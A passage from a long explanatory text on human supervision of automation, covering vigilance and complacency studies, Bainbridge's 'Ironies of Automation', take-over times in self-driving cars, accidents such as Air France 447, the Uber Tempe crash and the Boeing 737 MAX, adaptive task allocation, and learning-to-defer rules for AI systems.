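It is less clear how much the level of reliability matters. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on detecting failures, describes another experiment from the same group in which people missed more failures as the automation became more reliable. It also cites a comparison in which people caught 70 per cent of engine faults when they did all the monitoring, but fewer than 40 per cent of those that an automatic monitor left for them. With the automatic monitor, pilots did somewhat better but still caught fewer than 60 per cent.

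An owner may not notice any of this. If a machine catches a share r of all faults, and a person catches a share h of the rest, together they catch

r + (1 − r) × h

Suppose one machine catches 87.5 per cent of faults and the inattentive person monitoring it catches 40 per cent of the rest, while a worse machine catches 56.25 per cent but the person monitoring it is alert and catches 80 per cent of the rest.

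better machine: 0.875 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 92.5 per cent

worse machine: 0.5625 + 0.4375 × 0.8 = 91.25 per cent

The two pairs look almost the same in normal running. If both machines fail completely and the human monitors carry on as before, the first pair catches 40 per cent of faults and the second catches 80 per cent.

### Does controlling help people notice?

People who control a process have to keep track of how it responds, so they might notice a change sooner than people who only watch it. In an experiment in Kessel and Wickens's *The Internal Model*, eighteen male students either used a stick to keep a cursor on a moving target or watched an autopilot do it. The autopilot roughly imitated a human operator, with a gain, a delay and a small random remnant.

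Several times in each 150-second trial, the control suddenly changed from a mixture of rate and acceleration control to nearly pure acceleration control. The student squeezed a trigger when he noticed the change. If he had not noticed within six seconds, the control gradually returned to normal.

Students who were steering noticed these changes faster and more accurately than students who were watching. After three days, six of the steerers became monitors, and they detected changes better than people monitoring for the first time. Six other students monitored in both halves of the experiment and did not improve in this way, so familiarity with the equipment does not explain the gain. The last six monitored first and then steered. They had a small advantage on their first day of testing as steerers, but it was not statistically reliable and disappeared the next day. *The Transfer of Failure-Detection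 Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982) reported the same pattern.

Their explanation was that a person who is steering feels his own hand working differently when the machine changes. But in another of their experiments, described by Gawron, people detected changes just as well with a stick that offered no resistance. That result counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a person can still feel how far his hand has moved.

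In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris found a similar problem in a task that involved decisions instead of steering. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. When the system failed, people who had relied on it took longer to decide, and their situation awareness had been lower. Both effects were smaller for people who had kept more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the change from actively working with information to passively receiving it.

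*Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings* (Ephrath and Curry, 1977) had reported the opposite result. Fifteen professional pilots flew simulated approaches with no view outside the cockpit. The autopilot flew the whole approach, only its sideways or vertical part, or nothing. Pilots noticed a failure significantly faster when the autopilot was flying the part that failed. According to Gawron, the only failures they missed altogether were in a part they were flying by hand.

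In 1981 the engineer William Rouse suggested that both results could be right, because controlling a system helps a person detect a failure only if it supplies direct clues and leaves the person enough capacity to use them. Otherwise it only adds to the workload. Kessel and Wickens's students had a simple task and a fault that changed how the stick behaved, whereas Ephrath and Curry's pilots had a panel of instruments to read and their workload was highest when they were flying by hand.

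Rouse proposed this after seeing the results, and the two experiments differed in many other ways. A recent study tests his idea better because the same pilots faced two kinds of failure. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) had 20 airline and commercial pilots fly a simulated twin-engine propeller aircraft. In some flights one engine slowly lost power, which showed on a gauge. In others ice built up and gradually pushed the nose upwards, and no instrument showed it.

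| | Engine failure | Icing |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to notice, on autopilot | 20.4 seconds | 77.7 seconds |
| Average time to notice, by hand | 20.8 seconds | 69.8 seconds |
| Commonest clue, on autopilot | Engine pressure gauge | Movement of the control column |
| Commonest clue, by hand | Aircraft rolling and turning | Having to keep trimming the nose down |

Flying by hand made no difference to how soon pilots noticed the engine failure. It may have helped them notice the ice sooner, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). This is roughly what Rouse's explanation predicts. On autopilot, pilots had time to read the engine gauge, and 13 of the 20 found the failure that way, compared with 7 when flying by hand. With ice, there was no gauge to read, and the best clue was in the controls.

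With the autopilot on, eight pilots noticed the ice only when the aircraft began to stall. Two noticed it that late even when flying by hand, and they had apparently been pushing the nose down without realizing it. The crossover model describes pilots who adapt to whatever aircraft they are given, and here that adaptation hid the fault from them.

In a simulator, pilots who kept their hands on the control column while the autopilot flew noticed the ice an average of 23 seconds earlier than those who didn't. The pilots chose whether to do this, and careful pilots may be more likely to, so the contact itself may not account for the whole difference. Holding the column could help only because the autopilot moved it while flying. In some newer fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick stays still under autopilot, so holding it wouldn't provide the same cue.

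### Skills that go unused

A person can notice a failure at once and still be unable to do the job. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of doctors at four Polish centres who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. The centres had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the video, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after.

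Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The drop of 6 percentage points could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 of these examinations.

Nobody had assigned patients at random, so the later ones may have had fewer growths, and the doctors' workload may have changed too. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of examinations. Doctors used to seeing a marker on the screen might instead search less actively when there isn't one, and that habit could disappear as quickly as it formed. Researchers would need to withdraw the system and follow the same doctors for some months to tell whether they had lost skill or formed a temporary habit.

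In 2014 Stephen Casner of NASA and his colleagues tested how well 16 airline pilots had retained their skills, using a Boeing 747 simulator with various kinds of automation switched off. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that the automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next along the route, and recognizing that an instrument had failed. A test of flying skill that covers only hand movements could easily miss these problems.

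### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) had already combined most of these difficulties into one argument in *Ironies of Automation*. She was a psychologist at University College London, writing mainly about industrial plants, and her five-page paper reports no experiment of her own.

She begins with designers who regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove him. Designers make errors too, and they still leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. She thought this leftover allocation gave people an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support. Most of the remaining work is watching the automatic equipment and taking over from it.

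Taking over by hand needs practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Without practice, operators first get worse at judging the size and timing of corrections, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". If the process responds oddly, he cannot easily tell whether the fault or his own clumsy correction caused it. He also takes over when something is wrong, so he needs more skill than usual.

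People need knowledge to diagnose a fault, and they acquire it mainly by trying things and seeing what happens, then retain it by using it. In the early 1980s, many operators of automated plants had once run the process by hand. Bainbridge reports a concern that these plants were relying on skills that the next generation would never acquire. Kessel and Wickens found a similar effect on a small scale in students, who monitored better after three days of manual control.

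Even an operator with the right skill and knowledge needs to know what the process is doing now. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm must start without this preparation.

Bainbridge overstates how poorly people watch. She cites Mackworth for the claim that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens, but Mackworth's subjects still detected most of the signals, even though they got worse. Her practical conclusion, that an automatic alarm should do the watching, still holds for a plant that needs to catch every serious fault. But then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and an operator whose alarms have worked for years will not be checking them. Making the operator keep a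 log may not help either, because, as Bainbridge observed, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The owner installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, yet expects the operator to check them. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task, which is true if the operator has to repeat the computer's reasoning at the same speed. But checking a result is often much easier than producing it. A pilot cannot calculate control movements as quickly as an autopilot, but he can see from the altimeter that the aircraft is 300 feet too high. Checking is difficult when the operator has no independent way to judge the result.

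She concluded that automation can remove the easy parts of a job and make the difficult parts harder. The most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may therefore require the most spending on training. She also knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She connected this with the value people place on being skilled, which comes partly from knowing they could take over if they had to.

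### The remedies she proposed

What a designer should do depends first on how quickly a failure develops and whether the process can safely stop.

| Situation | Bainbridge's advice |
|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | Stop automatically |
| The process can wait several minutes | Let a person work out what is happening and act |
| There is less time than that, but more than a few seconds | Drill the first responses in a realistic simulator, and automate any that the person has no time for |
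| Harm follows within a few seconds | Provide a reliable automatic response |

She thought nobody should build the process if a failure in the last row would have unacceptable consequences and no reliable response to it is possible.

For monitoring, Bainbridge recommended alarms, including alarms on other alarms, and displays that show target values beside actual ones. She wanted automatic equipment to fail obviously. A controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault hides it until the controller can no longer compensate, as did the reactor controller that drew on its reserves to replace leaking water and the autopilot that pushed the nose down against the ice. She therefore wanted equipment to report unusual changes even while it was successfully correcting them. Where a person must follow a computer's decisions in detail, she accepted that the computer might have to use a slower or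 less efficient method that the person can understand.

To preserve skill, she suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. A simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce an unforeseen fault, so operators should also practise general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in a plant to supply the intelligence.

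### How long a take-over takes

Driving researchers have studied the moment of take-over in most detail. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself, then sounds a warning, and the experimenter measures how long the driver takes to steer or brake. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 such studies in 2019 and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a normal motorway speed, the car travels

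30 × 2.7 = 81 metres

in that time.

A designer who allowed only the average takeover time would leave many drivers too little time. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over from the automation when there was no emergency. Their responses took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 108 km/h, a car travels about 770 metres in 25.7 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a phone or another device, or doing anything else that needed their eyes. They also took longer when the request was only visual, and when it was their first take-over in the experiment. They responded faster in urgent situations, partly because a driver who will hit an obstacle in five seconds has to respond before then to avoid it. Take-over times therefore depend partly on how much time drivers had, and do not show how long a driver needs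 to take over well.

A driver who has touched the wheel may not yet be in full control. Natasha Merat and colleagues reported in 2014 that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering, in which time a car at motorway speed travels more than a kilometre.

Most of these experiments also leave out the time a driver would need to notice a failure, because the car announces it. Results from aviation suggest that noticing one can take minutes. Gawron describes a simulator study in which pilots responded to a violent uncommanded roll in 1.1 to 4.9 seconds, but took between 13 seconds and more than four minutes to respond to a slow drift in the instrument that shows the aircraft's attitude. A slow fault initially leaves the pilot more time to act, but all of that time may pass before he notices the fault.

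### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot switched itself off and sounded a warning. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the co-pilot who was flying took the controls almost immediately. The usual response to unreliable airspeed is to hold a known combination of nose angle and engine power, but he pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet and stalled. The airspeed readings had largely recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognized the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

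The failure was obvious to the crew, who responded within seconds and soon remarked that they had lost their speed readings. But they lacked an accurate picture of what the aircraft was doing and the skill to fly it in that state. The accident is often used as an example of pilots who stopped paying attention to their automation, which the report doesn't support.

The co-pilots may never have learned that skill. The BEA found that neither had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, or to handle unreliable airspeed there. This supports Bainbridge's point about operators who never get the chance to learn more than it supports the idea that skill fades through disuse. The aircraft also gave them misleading feedback. Its stall warning stopped when the measured speed became too low for the system to accept, and could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

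### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with one person behind the wheel to take over if necessary. It struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and did not correctly predict her path. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

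No driver can take over in 0.2 seconds, so the alert was useless. The operator could have helped only by watching the road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. She had looked at her phone repeatedly throughout the trip, and looked up about a second before impact.

This is much closer to the gauge experiments than to Mackworth's clock. Like the people in the laboratory, she had turned her attention to something else while the automation seemed to be working, rather than losing concentration from staring at the road. The NTSB named her failure to monitor as the probable cause, and listed Uber's lack of adequate measures against complacency as a contributing factor. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and some months earlier it had reduced the number of people in each test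 car from two to one. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

The crash therefore supports the idea of complacency, though one operator's use of a phone cannot show how most operators behave. It is not evidence for or against a loss of driving skill, because she had no chance to use her skills.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Warnings are among the best-supported measures, provided they arrive in time. Gawron cites a 1968 simulator study in which pilots missed 39 of 216 failures (18 per cent) when the autopilot went dead, but only 5 of 216 when the failure made the aircraft drift. A caution light reduced the number of misses. The study also supports Bainbridge's advice that automatic equipment should fail obviously. But a warning covers only failures that its designer foresaw or that the equipment can detect. The car in Tempe,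 for example, did not detect its own error about a pedestrian.

Mackworth found that shorter watches, breaks and feedback help with fading attention. Rest breaks seem much less likely to cure complacency, because it appeared within 20 minutes and disappeared when people had no competing task. Removing the other work would probably help, but it would leave people with nothing to do except watch, as in Mackworth's clock test, where their attention faded.

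Telling people to be careful seems to do little by itself. Parasuraman and colleagues had told their subjects that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. Varying the computer's reliability worked far better, but that is awkward to build into real equipment. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often on purpose, because the operator would stop trusting it.

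Practice at controlling a process improves later monitoring, at least over a few days with a simple task. Controls that move with the autopilot seem useful when nothing else shows the fault, but the evidence from the icing flights is partly confounded because pilots chose for themselves whether to hold the controls.

Giving operators some of the thinking to do may also protect their ability to work alone. In a study from 2000 that Gawron describes, 30 students of maritime operations dealt with faults in a ship's systems. One computer aid diagnosed the problem by itself, and the other required the student to enter values from the affected equipment. Both gave the same advice, but students took more wrong actions with the fully automatic one. After the experimenters removed the aids, the students who had entered values approached new problems more methodically. Nobody has shown that this advantage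 lasts for months, as a plant would need it to. Operators can also stay in practice by taking back control from time to time, as Bainbridge proposed they do in each shift.

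## Moving functions during operation, and who has the last word

In adaptive allocation, functions move between person and machine during operation, at the initiative of either. An operator who takes back control during a shift, for example, changes the allocation while the plant is running. Design procedures usually settle the allocation beforehand, but an airliner could hardly fly with a fixed allocation. Inagaki (2003) points out in *Adaptive Automation* that pilots usually control the route and altitude themselves at take-off, give both to the automation in cruise, and may take one back during the descent.

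### Help when the queue grows

The engineer William Rouse traced the idea to a project the US Air Force sponsored at the University of Illinois in 1974. His group wanted to put artificial intelligence in the cockpit, and found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose actions that were each reasonable but conflicted. The Fitts list was no help, because either could do many of the tasks acceptably. Rouse asked why a task should belong to only one of them. In *Human-Computer Interaction in Multitask Situations* (1977), he proposed that their responsibilities overlap.

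Chu and Rouse (1979), in *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations*, made the computer a back-up for the pilot, the reverse of the usual arrangement. They described the cockpit with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Events such as a low fuel reading arrive at random, like customers in a shop, and the pilot serves them one at a time. The computer is a second server that works only when the line gets too long. The length of the line is

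N = c1·n1 + c2·n2 + … + cK·nK

where n1 is the number of events waiting in the first of K aircraft systems and c1 is the cost of keeping one of them waiting. The computer comes on when N rises above an upper threshold, M, and goes off when N falls to a lower one, m.

Suppose every event has a cost of 1 and takes 20 seconds to handle, M is 2, and m is 0. Four events, A to D, arrive five seconds apart.

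| Time (seconds) | What happens | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A arrives and the pilot starts on it | None |
| 5 | B arrives | B |
| 10 | C arrives | B, C |
| 15 | D arrives, N reaches 3, and the computer comes on and takes B | C, D |
| 20 | The pilot finishes A and takes C | D |
| 35 | The computer finishes B and takes D | None |
| 55 | The computer finishes D and goes off | None |

The four events take an average of 30 seconds from arrival to completion (20, 30, 30 and 40). A pilot working alone would average 42.5 seconds (20, 35, 50 and 65). The gap between the thresholds keeps the computer from switching on and off with every arrival. In this example, N drops back to 2 as soon as the computer takes B, so with a single threshold the computer would leave D for the pilot.

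If the computer's help carries no penalty, the best policy in this model is to leave it on all the time. Chu and Rouse decided against this because they expected the pilot to do the tasks better when there was time for them, and because people with too little to do get worse at their work. They therefore looked for thresholds that would keep the pilot busy about 70 per cent of the time. In a simulation with six systems and an autopilot flying, the upper threshold was 7 when events were infrequent and 3 when they came twice as often. If the pilot also had to fly by hand, the thresholds dropped to 3 and 1.

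In *Pilot Decision Making in a Computer-Aided Flight Management Situation*, they tested the policy on eight engineering students, who flew a simulated Boeing 707 and worked through a checklist whenever one of six dials showed an event. Before acting, the computer flashed a symbol for up to four seconds so that the student could take the event instead. These are the average times from an event's arrival to its completion when events were frequent:

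| Who was flying | No help | Fixed threshold | Lower threshold during manual flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 15.8 s | 13.2 s | Not tested |
| Student | 27.8 s | 19.2 s | Not tested |
| Autopilot that sometimes failed | 19.0 s | 15.5 s | 13.3 s |

Help made the most difference when the students were busiest, and almost none when the autopilot was flying and there were few events. Lowering the threshold for help after an autopilot failure cut the delay further. The students did not report less effort, however, perhaps because they were too busy recovering the aircraft to notice the extra help.

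The computer in this experiment never made a mistake, so nobody had to check its work. In a real cockpit, checking would use up some of the time saved.

### Triggers that misfire

Counting the events waiting for the operator's attention works when they appear on dials. In many jobs the demands on the operator are harder to see, so designers have tried other signals.

| Trigger | Example | How it can misfire |
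|---|---|---|
| An event | A missile approaches a ship | One operator finds the event overwhelming and another finds it routine |
| Measured performance | The operator misses several faults | Help comes only after performance has fallen |
| Estimated workload | A model adds up the demands of current tasks | The model describes an average operator, or the wrong strategy |
| Physiological signals | Heart rate rises or pupils widen | The signal also changes for reasons unrelated to the work |

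Events are the easiest trigger to use for moving functions between people and machines. The US Navy's Aegis defence system has one mode in which the operator must press the fire button and another that acts without the operator, because there may be no time for a person to respond. A rule based on events needs only a reliable way to detect them, but it does not take the operator's condition into account.

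Measured performance reflects the person, but with a delay. Suppose a computer takes over the gauges when an operator's average score for the past ten minutes drops below 70 per cent. A three-minute emergency may be over before the average falls that far, and the computer then takes over the gauges just as the operator has time for them again. Averaging over a shorter period would detect the drop sooner, but ordinary bad luck could also trigger the takeover. Physiological sensors can record continuously, even from a supervisor who hardly touches the controls, but Inagaki notes that they can be oversensitive and that some operators will not want a machine measuring them all day.

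A good model could predict overload and trigger help before it happens. In 1999 David Kaber and Jennifer Riley used worsening performance on a secondary task as an early sign that the main task needed help, and found a benefit. This method requires a secondary task on which performance declines before performance on the main task does, and in a real control room that secondary task may itself be important.

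Automation can also take over too much or too often. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping the operator's workload within a band, since too little work can be as disastrous as too much. If the band is narrow, control may keep switching back and forth. Scallen and two colleagues had a tracking task alternate between person and machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and found that very short cycles disrupted performance. The operator has to work out the state of the task each time it comes back.

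### Ten minutes of manual control

Returning a function to the operator can be useful even when the machine is performing it well. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used much the same tasks as the earlier gauge experiments, over three 30-minute sessions. A computer again handled the gauges. One group got the gauges back for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people who had been monitoring badly got them back. For everyone else, the computer handled the gauges throughout.

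Everyone was poor at noticing the computer's failures during the first 40 minutes. Two groups then handled the gauges manually for ten minutes. After the computer took over again, both groups detected significantly more of its failures than before, even though they still had their other tasks to do.

This is better evidence for Bainbridge's proposal than her own argument was, at least as a remedy for poor monitoring. It also suggests that the remedy can be simple, because the first group followed a timetable and needed no sensors or model of workload. But the benefit was measured over the following 40 minutes, so the study doesn't show whether a turn at the controls would still help a week later. Ten minutes with some gauges is also a much smaller interruption than ten minutes running a refinery by hand, and a plant would have to choose a safe moment to hand over control.

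### Who asks for the change

People generally know things about their own plans that a sensor cannot measure, which is a reason to let them choose when to hand work over. Inagaki reviews a 1991 experiment by Hancock, Arthur and Caird in which people managed resources more efficiently when they could decide whether to automate a tracking task. In later experiments from the same group, however, operator-initiated changes could be less useful than machine-initiated ones when workload rose abruptly, and tired people were less likely to switch the automation on when they should have.

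Rouse pointed out in 1988 that operators have the least time to ask for help when they most need it, and that if they have time to instruct and supervise an assistant, they could probably do the job alone. But a machine that steps in unasked may surprise the operator, who then has to work out what it has taken over.

Delegation reduces the effort an operator needs to ask a machine to do something. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman based their version on a sports team's playbook. A coach calls the name of a play, and the players, who have practised it, know what to do and how much they may improvise. For this to work with machines, the operator and the computer need a shared description of the task, divided into smaller and smaller parts.

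A person running several uncrewed aircraft might give the order "watch the bridge" and leave the details to the computer. With more time, the same person could choose which aircraft to send, forbid flights over the town, or draw one aircraft's route by hand. These instructions apply at different levels of the same task hierarchy, so the operator chooses how much to automate each job when giving the order. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) describes such an interface for teams of vehicles.

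*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) tested a simple playbook in three experiments. People supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, point-by-point steering or both. The main result was that the flexible delegation interface improved system performance. A playbook suits a game because the same few situations recur, but plays are less obviously useful when none of them fits. An operator used to calling plays might then choose the nearest one, or find steering by hand difficult for lack of practice.

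### Passing on the hard cases

Machine learning has its own form of adaptive allocation, called learning to defer. A program handles a stream of cases and passes some of them to a person. Early work by David Madras and colleagues in 2018, and by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag in 2020, treated the choice of cases as something the program could learn. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the basic rule, which is to consult the expert when doing so reduces the expected loss by more than the consultation costs:

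defer if model's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of asking

Suppose a program reads X-rays for fractures. A wrong reading costs 100 units and a radiologist's time costs 5.

| | Clear image | Blurred image |
|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of error | 3% | 30% |
| Model's expected loss | 3 | 30 |
| Radiologist's chance of error | 2% | 15% |
| Radiologist's expected loss plus cost of asking | 2 + 5 = 7 | 15 + 5 = 20 |
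| Who reads it | Model | Radiologist |

The radiologist is better than the model at both images, so a designer who gave each function to the better performer would send her both. The rule sends her only the image where her advantage is large enough. If the second image were so blurred that she would be wrong 28 per cent of the time, her total would be 33 and the rule would leave it with the model, so a model's lack of confidence isn't a sufficient reason to defer.

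*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* used data from the Norwegian screening programme, where two radiologists had read every examination. It estimated what would have happened if the AI system had dismissed the 70 per cent of examinations it rated least suspicious. The system would have dismissed 107 of the 5,977 cancers that screening had found (1.8 per cent), or about one for every 6,700 examinations that nobody would have had to read. Whether this is acceptable under the rule depends on how much weight someone gives to a missed cancer, and to the other cancers that radiologists might find with the time they saved.

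Language models need a similar rule when they work on someone's behalf. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, assume for simplicity that the person is always right. The model should then ask whenever its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

If an error is four times as bad as asking a person, a model should decide for itself only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. In one study, eight models were given decisions such as whether a lender had approved a loan, along with the accuracy of a simple prediction rule, and the researchers recorded how often each model passed the decision on. One model passed on half its decisions when the stated accuracy was about 53 per cent, while others passed on half at over 90 per cent. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious, so a company that replaced one model with another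 could unintentionally change how much work reached its staff.

Telling a small model the costs improved its choices only slightly, from 62 to 64 per cent correct. Also giving it time to reason raised the figure to 79 per cent. Training it on worked calculations made its choices almost perfect, even on a kind of decision it had not trained on. But the prompt had supplied the model's accuracy. Without that number, the model made up estimates, and its score fell to about 84 per cent. Newer models may do better, but an agent in ordinary use seldom receives a reliable figure for its own accuracy.

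The other half of the rule, the person's expected loss, is no more stable. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained programs on chest X-rays in which one class made up 3 per cent of the examples. When the programs deferred about a tenth of all cases, they deferred between 38 and 48 per cent of the rare class. The people receiving the deferred cases therefore see a different mixture from the full set. In a separate experiment, 226 people each classified 150 galaxies, and those who saw a set dominated by one kind were less accurate on that kind. They may have expected more variety and begun to doubt correct answers when the same one kept coming up. A designer who measures people's accuracy on an ordinary mixture may therefore misjudge their accuracy on the deferred cases.

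Fatigue also changes the number. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models the person's accuracy as rising at first with practice and then falling as cases accumulate, so each deferral affects whether the next is worthwhile. This brings back Rouse's concern with how busy the person is, which the simple rule omits.

Deferral also forces a choice between two judgements when it might be better to combine them. In a synthetic example in *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), the program has one clue and the person has another. Neither clue is enough on its own, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them gets some cases wrong. A doctor who knows where the patient hurts and a program that has seen the X-ray are in a similar position. Jordan's objection to making people and machines compete applies here too.

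### One or two seconds on the runway

A program that defers to a person chooses when that person makes the decision. Billings wanted the person to have authority instead, and always be able to overrule the machine. Inagaki agrees that this principle is reasonable, but denies that it is always safest.

His main case is an engine failure during take-off. Before the aircraft reaches a speed called V1, the pilot should stop. After V1, there may not be enough runway left to stop, so the pilot should take off and come back to land. Near V1, the pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, judge whether it is genuine, decide, and start to act.

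A rough calculation shows that hesitating adds more to the stopping distance at higher speeds. Suppose the aircraft gains 2 metres per second of speed every second and the brakes can remove 3. Stopping from 30 metres per second takes 30² ÷ (2 × 3) = 150 metres. If the pilot hesitates for two seconds, the aircraft covers 64 metres, reaches 34 metres per second and then needs 193 metres to stop, so the delay adds 107 metres. At 70 metres per second, the same delay adds 240 metres, and much less runway remains.

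Inagaki put false alerts, misunderstandings and the consequences of wrong or late decisions into a probabilistic model. Well below V1, the pilot should have authority, since there is time to catch a false alert. Very close to V1, the computer should have authority if the pilot might hesitate. In between, who should have it depends on the circumstances. He concluded that neither the pilot nor the computer should have final authority throughout the take-off.

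An alternative is to give pilots better information and leave them in charge. Existing displays showed "Engine failure", which the pilot had to interpret as stop before V1 and go after it. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found that displaying "Go" or "Abort" worked better. But according to Inagaki's later account, decisions were still less accurate than when authority passed to the computer if time ran short.

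The result depends on the costs and error rates in the model, and it would not hold if the computer misjudged V1. Other criteria can also give different answers. In a simulation of a burst steam-generator tube by Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki, the work was finished soonest when the computer acted unless the operator objected (level 6). The operator's workload was lowest when the computer acted first and reported afterwards (level 7), so having the computer ask permission was best on neither measure.

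### Machines that overrule people

Railway interlocking is among the oldest machines that can override a human operator. It prevents a signaller from setting two conflicting routes, or from clearing a signal while the points ahead are in the wrong position. If the equipment fails, the signals normally turn to danger by design and the trains stop. Failures are therefore usually safe, but they can cause long delays, and stopped trains tempt staff to work around the equipment.

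An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so overriding its pilot needs more care. The automatic ground-collision system for combat aircraft first warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot does not respond aggressively, the system takes over and flies the aircraft away from the ground. It acts very late, when a conscious pilot who intended to avoid the ground would normally have done so already. In 2016 it recovered an F-16 over Arizona after a student pilot had blacked out and could no longer make the decision.

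Flight-envelope protection works continuously. On an Airbus A320 in normal operation, a pilot can pull the stick fully back and the computers will still keep the wing from stalling. This lets a frightened pilot demand the steepest safe climb without judging it. On the Boeing 777, by contrast, a pilot who pulls or pushes hard enough can exceed the limits.

Envelope protection depends on accurate measurements. When the airspeed readings failed on Air France 447, the computers withdrew the stall protection, leaving the pilots with full authority when they were least able to use it. On a Qantas A330 in 2008, by contrast, the computers failed to filter out false spikes from one of the three air-data units and pushed the nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people. Having three sources of data made such an event rare but did not rule it out.

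Giving a machine the last word is easiest to defend when harm would come before a person could decide, independent measurements agree that the harm is coming, and the machine's action would do little damage if it were mistaken. People should keep the last word when they have time to think and can check the machine's evidence. The operator should have the last word over a slow process with a doubtful sensor, such as the gradual filling of a tank, even if the computer is usually right.

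### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, the software involved in the two 737 MAX crashes, failed nearly all of these tests. It moved the tailplane to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was not stalling. The pilot could interrupt it with a switch on the control column, but it started again after five seconds. The captain corrected it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who corrected it less effectively, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

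The pilots formally had the last word, because two switches between their seats could cut the electric power to the tailplane. A crew had used them on the same aircraft the day before and landed safely. But Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed, and the false reading also set off other warnings that divided their attention.

By March 2019 Boeing had told airlines about the software. An Ethiopian Airlines crew with the same fault did use the switches to cut the power, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the tailplane back with the hand wheel. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. The pilots' right to overrule the machine was of little use because they first had to identify the fault and then lacked the strength to reverse its effects.

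In the accidents, MCAS acted on one measurement while there was still time to compare it with another, and its mistaken action was as dangerous as the stall it was meant to prevent. These design faults are more specific than the argument, sometimes drawn from the accidents, that a machine should never overrule a pilot. When the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, it required MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagreed. The revised software can act only once for each high reading, and it cannot move the tailplane too far for the pilot to hold the nose up with the control column.

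## People who review automated decisions

In many offices and hospitals, a program recommends a decision and nothing happens until a person accepts, changes or rejects it. For example, a benefits officer opens a claim that the program has marked "refuse", reads the file, and signs the refusal or overturns it. On the 1978 list of levels of automation, this is level 4 or 5. The reviewer usually has minutes to decide, whereas the pilots of the 737 MAX had seconds. The reviewer also sees every case, unlike an expert who gets only the cases a program passes on.

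Reviewers seem to work in much better conditions than someone watching an autopilot. But they usually see the machine's answer before forming an opinion, and may find that answer hard to set aside.

### Following advice and refusing it

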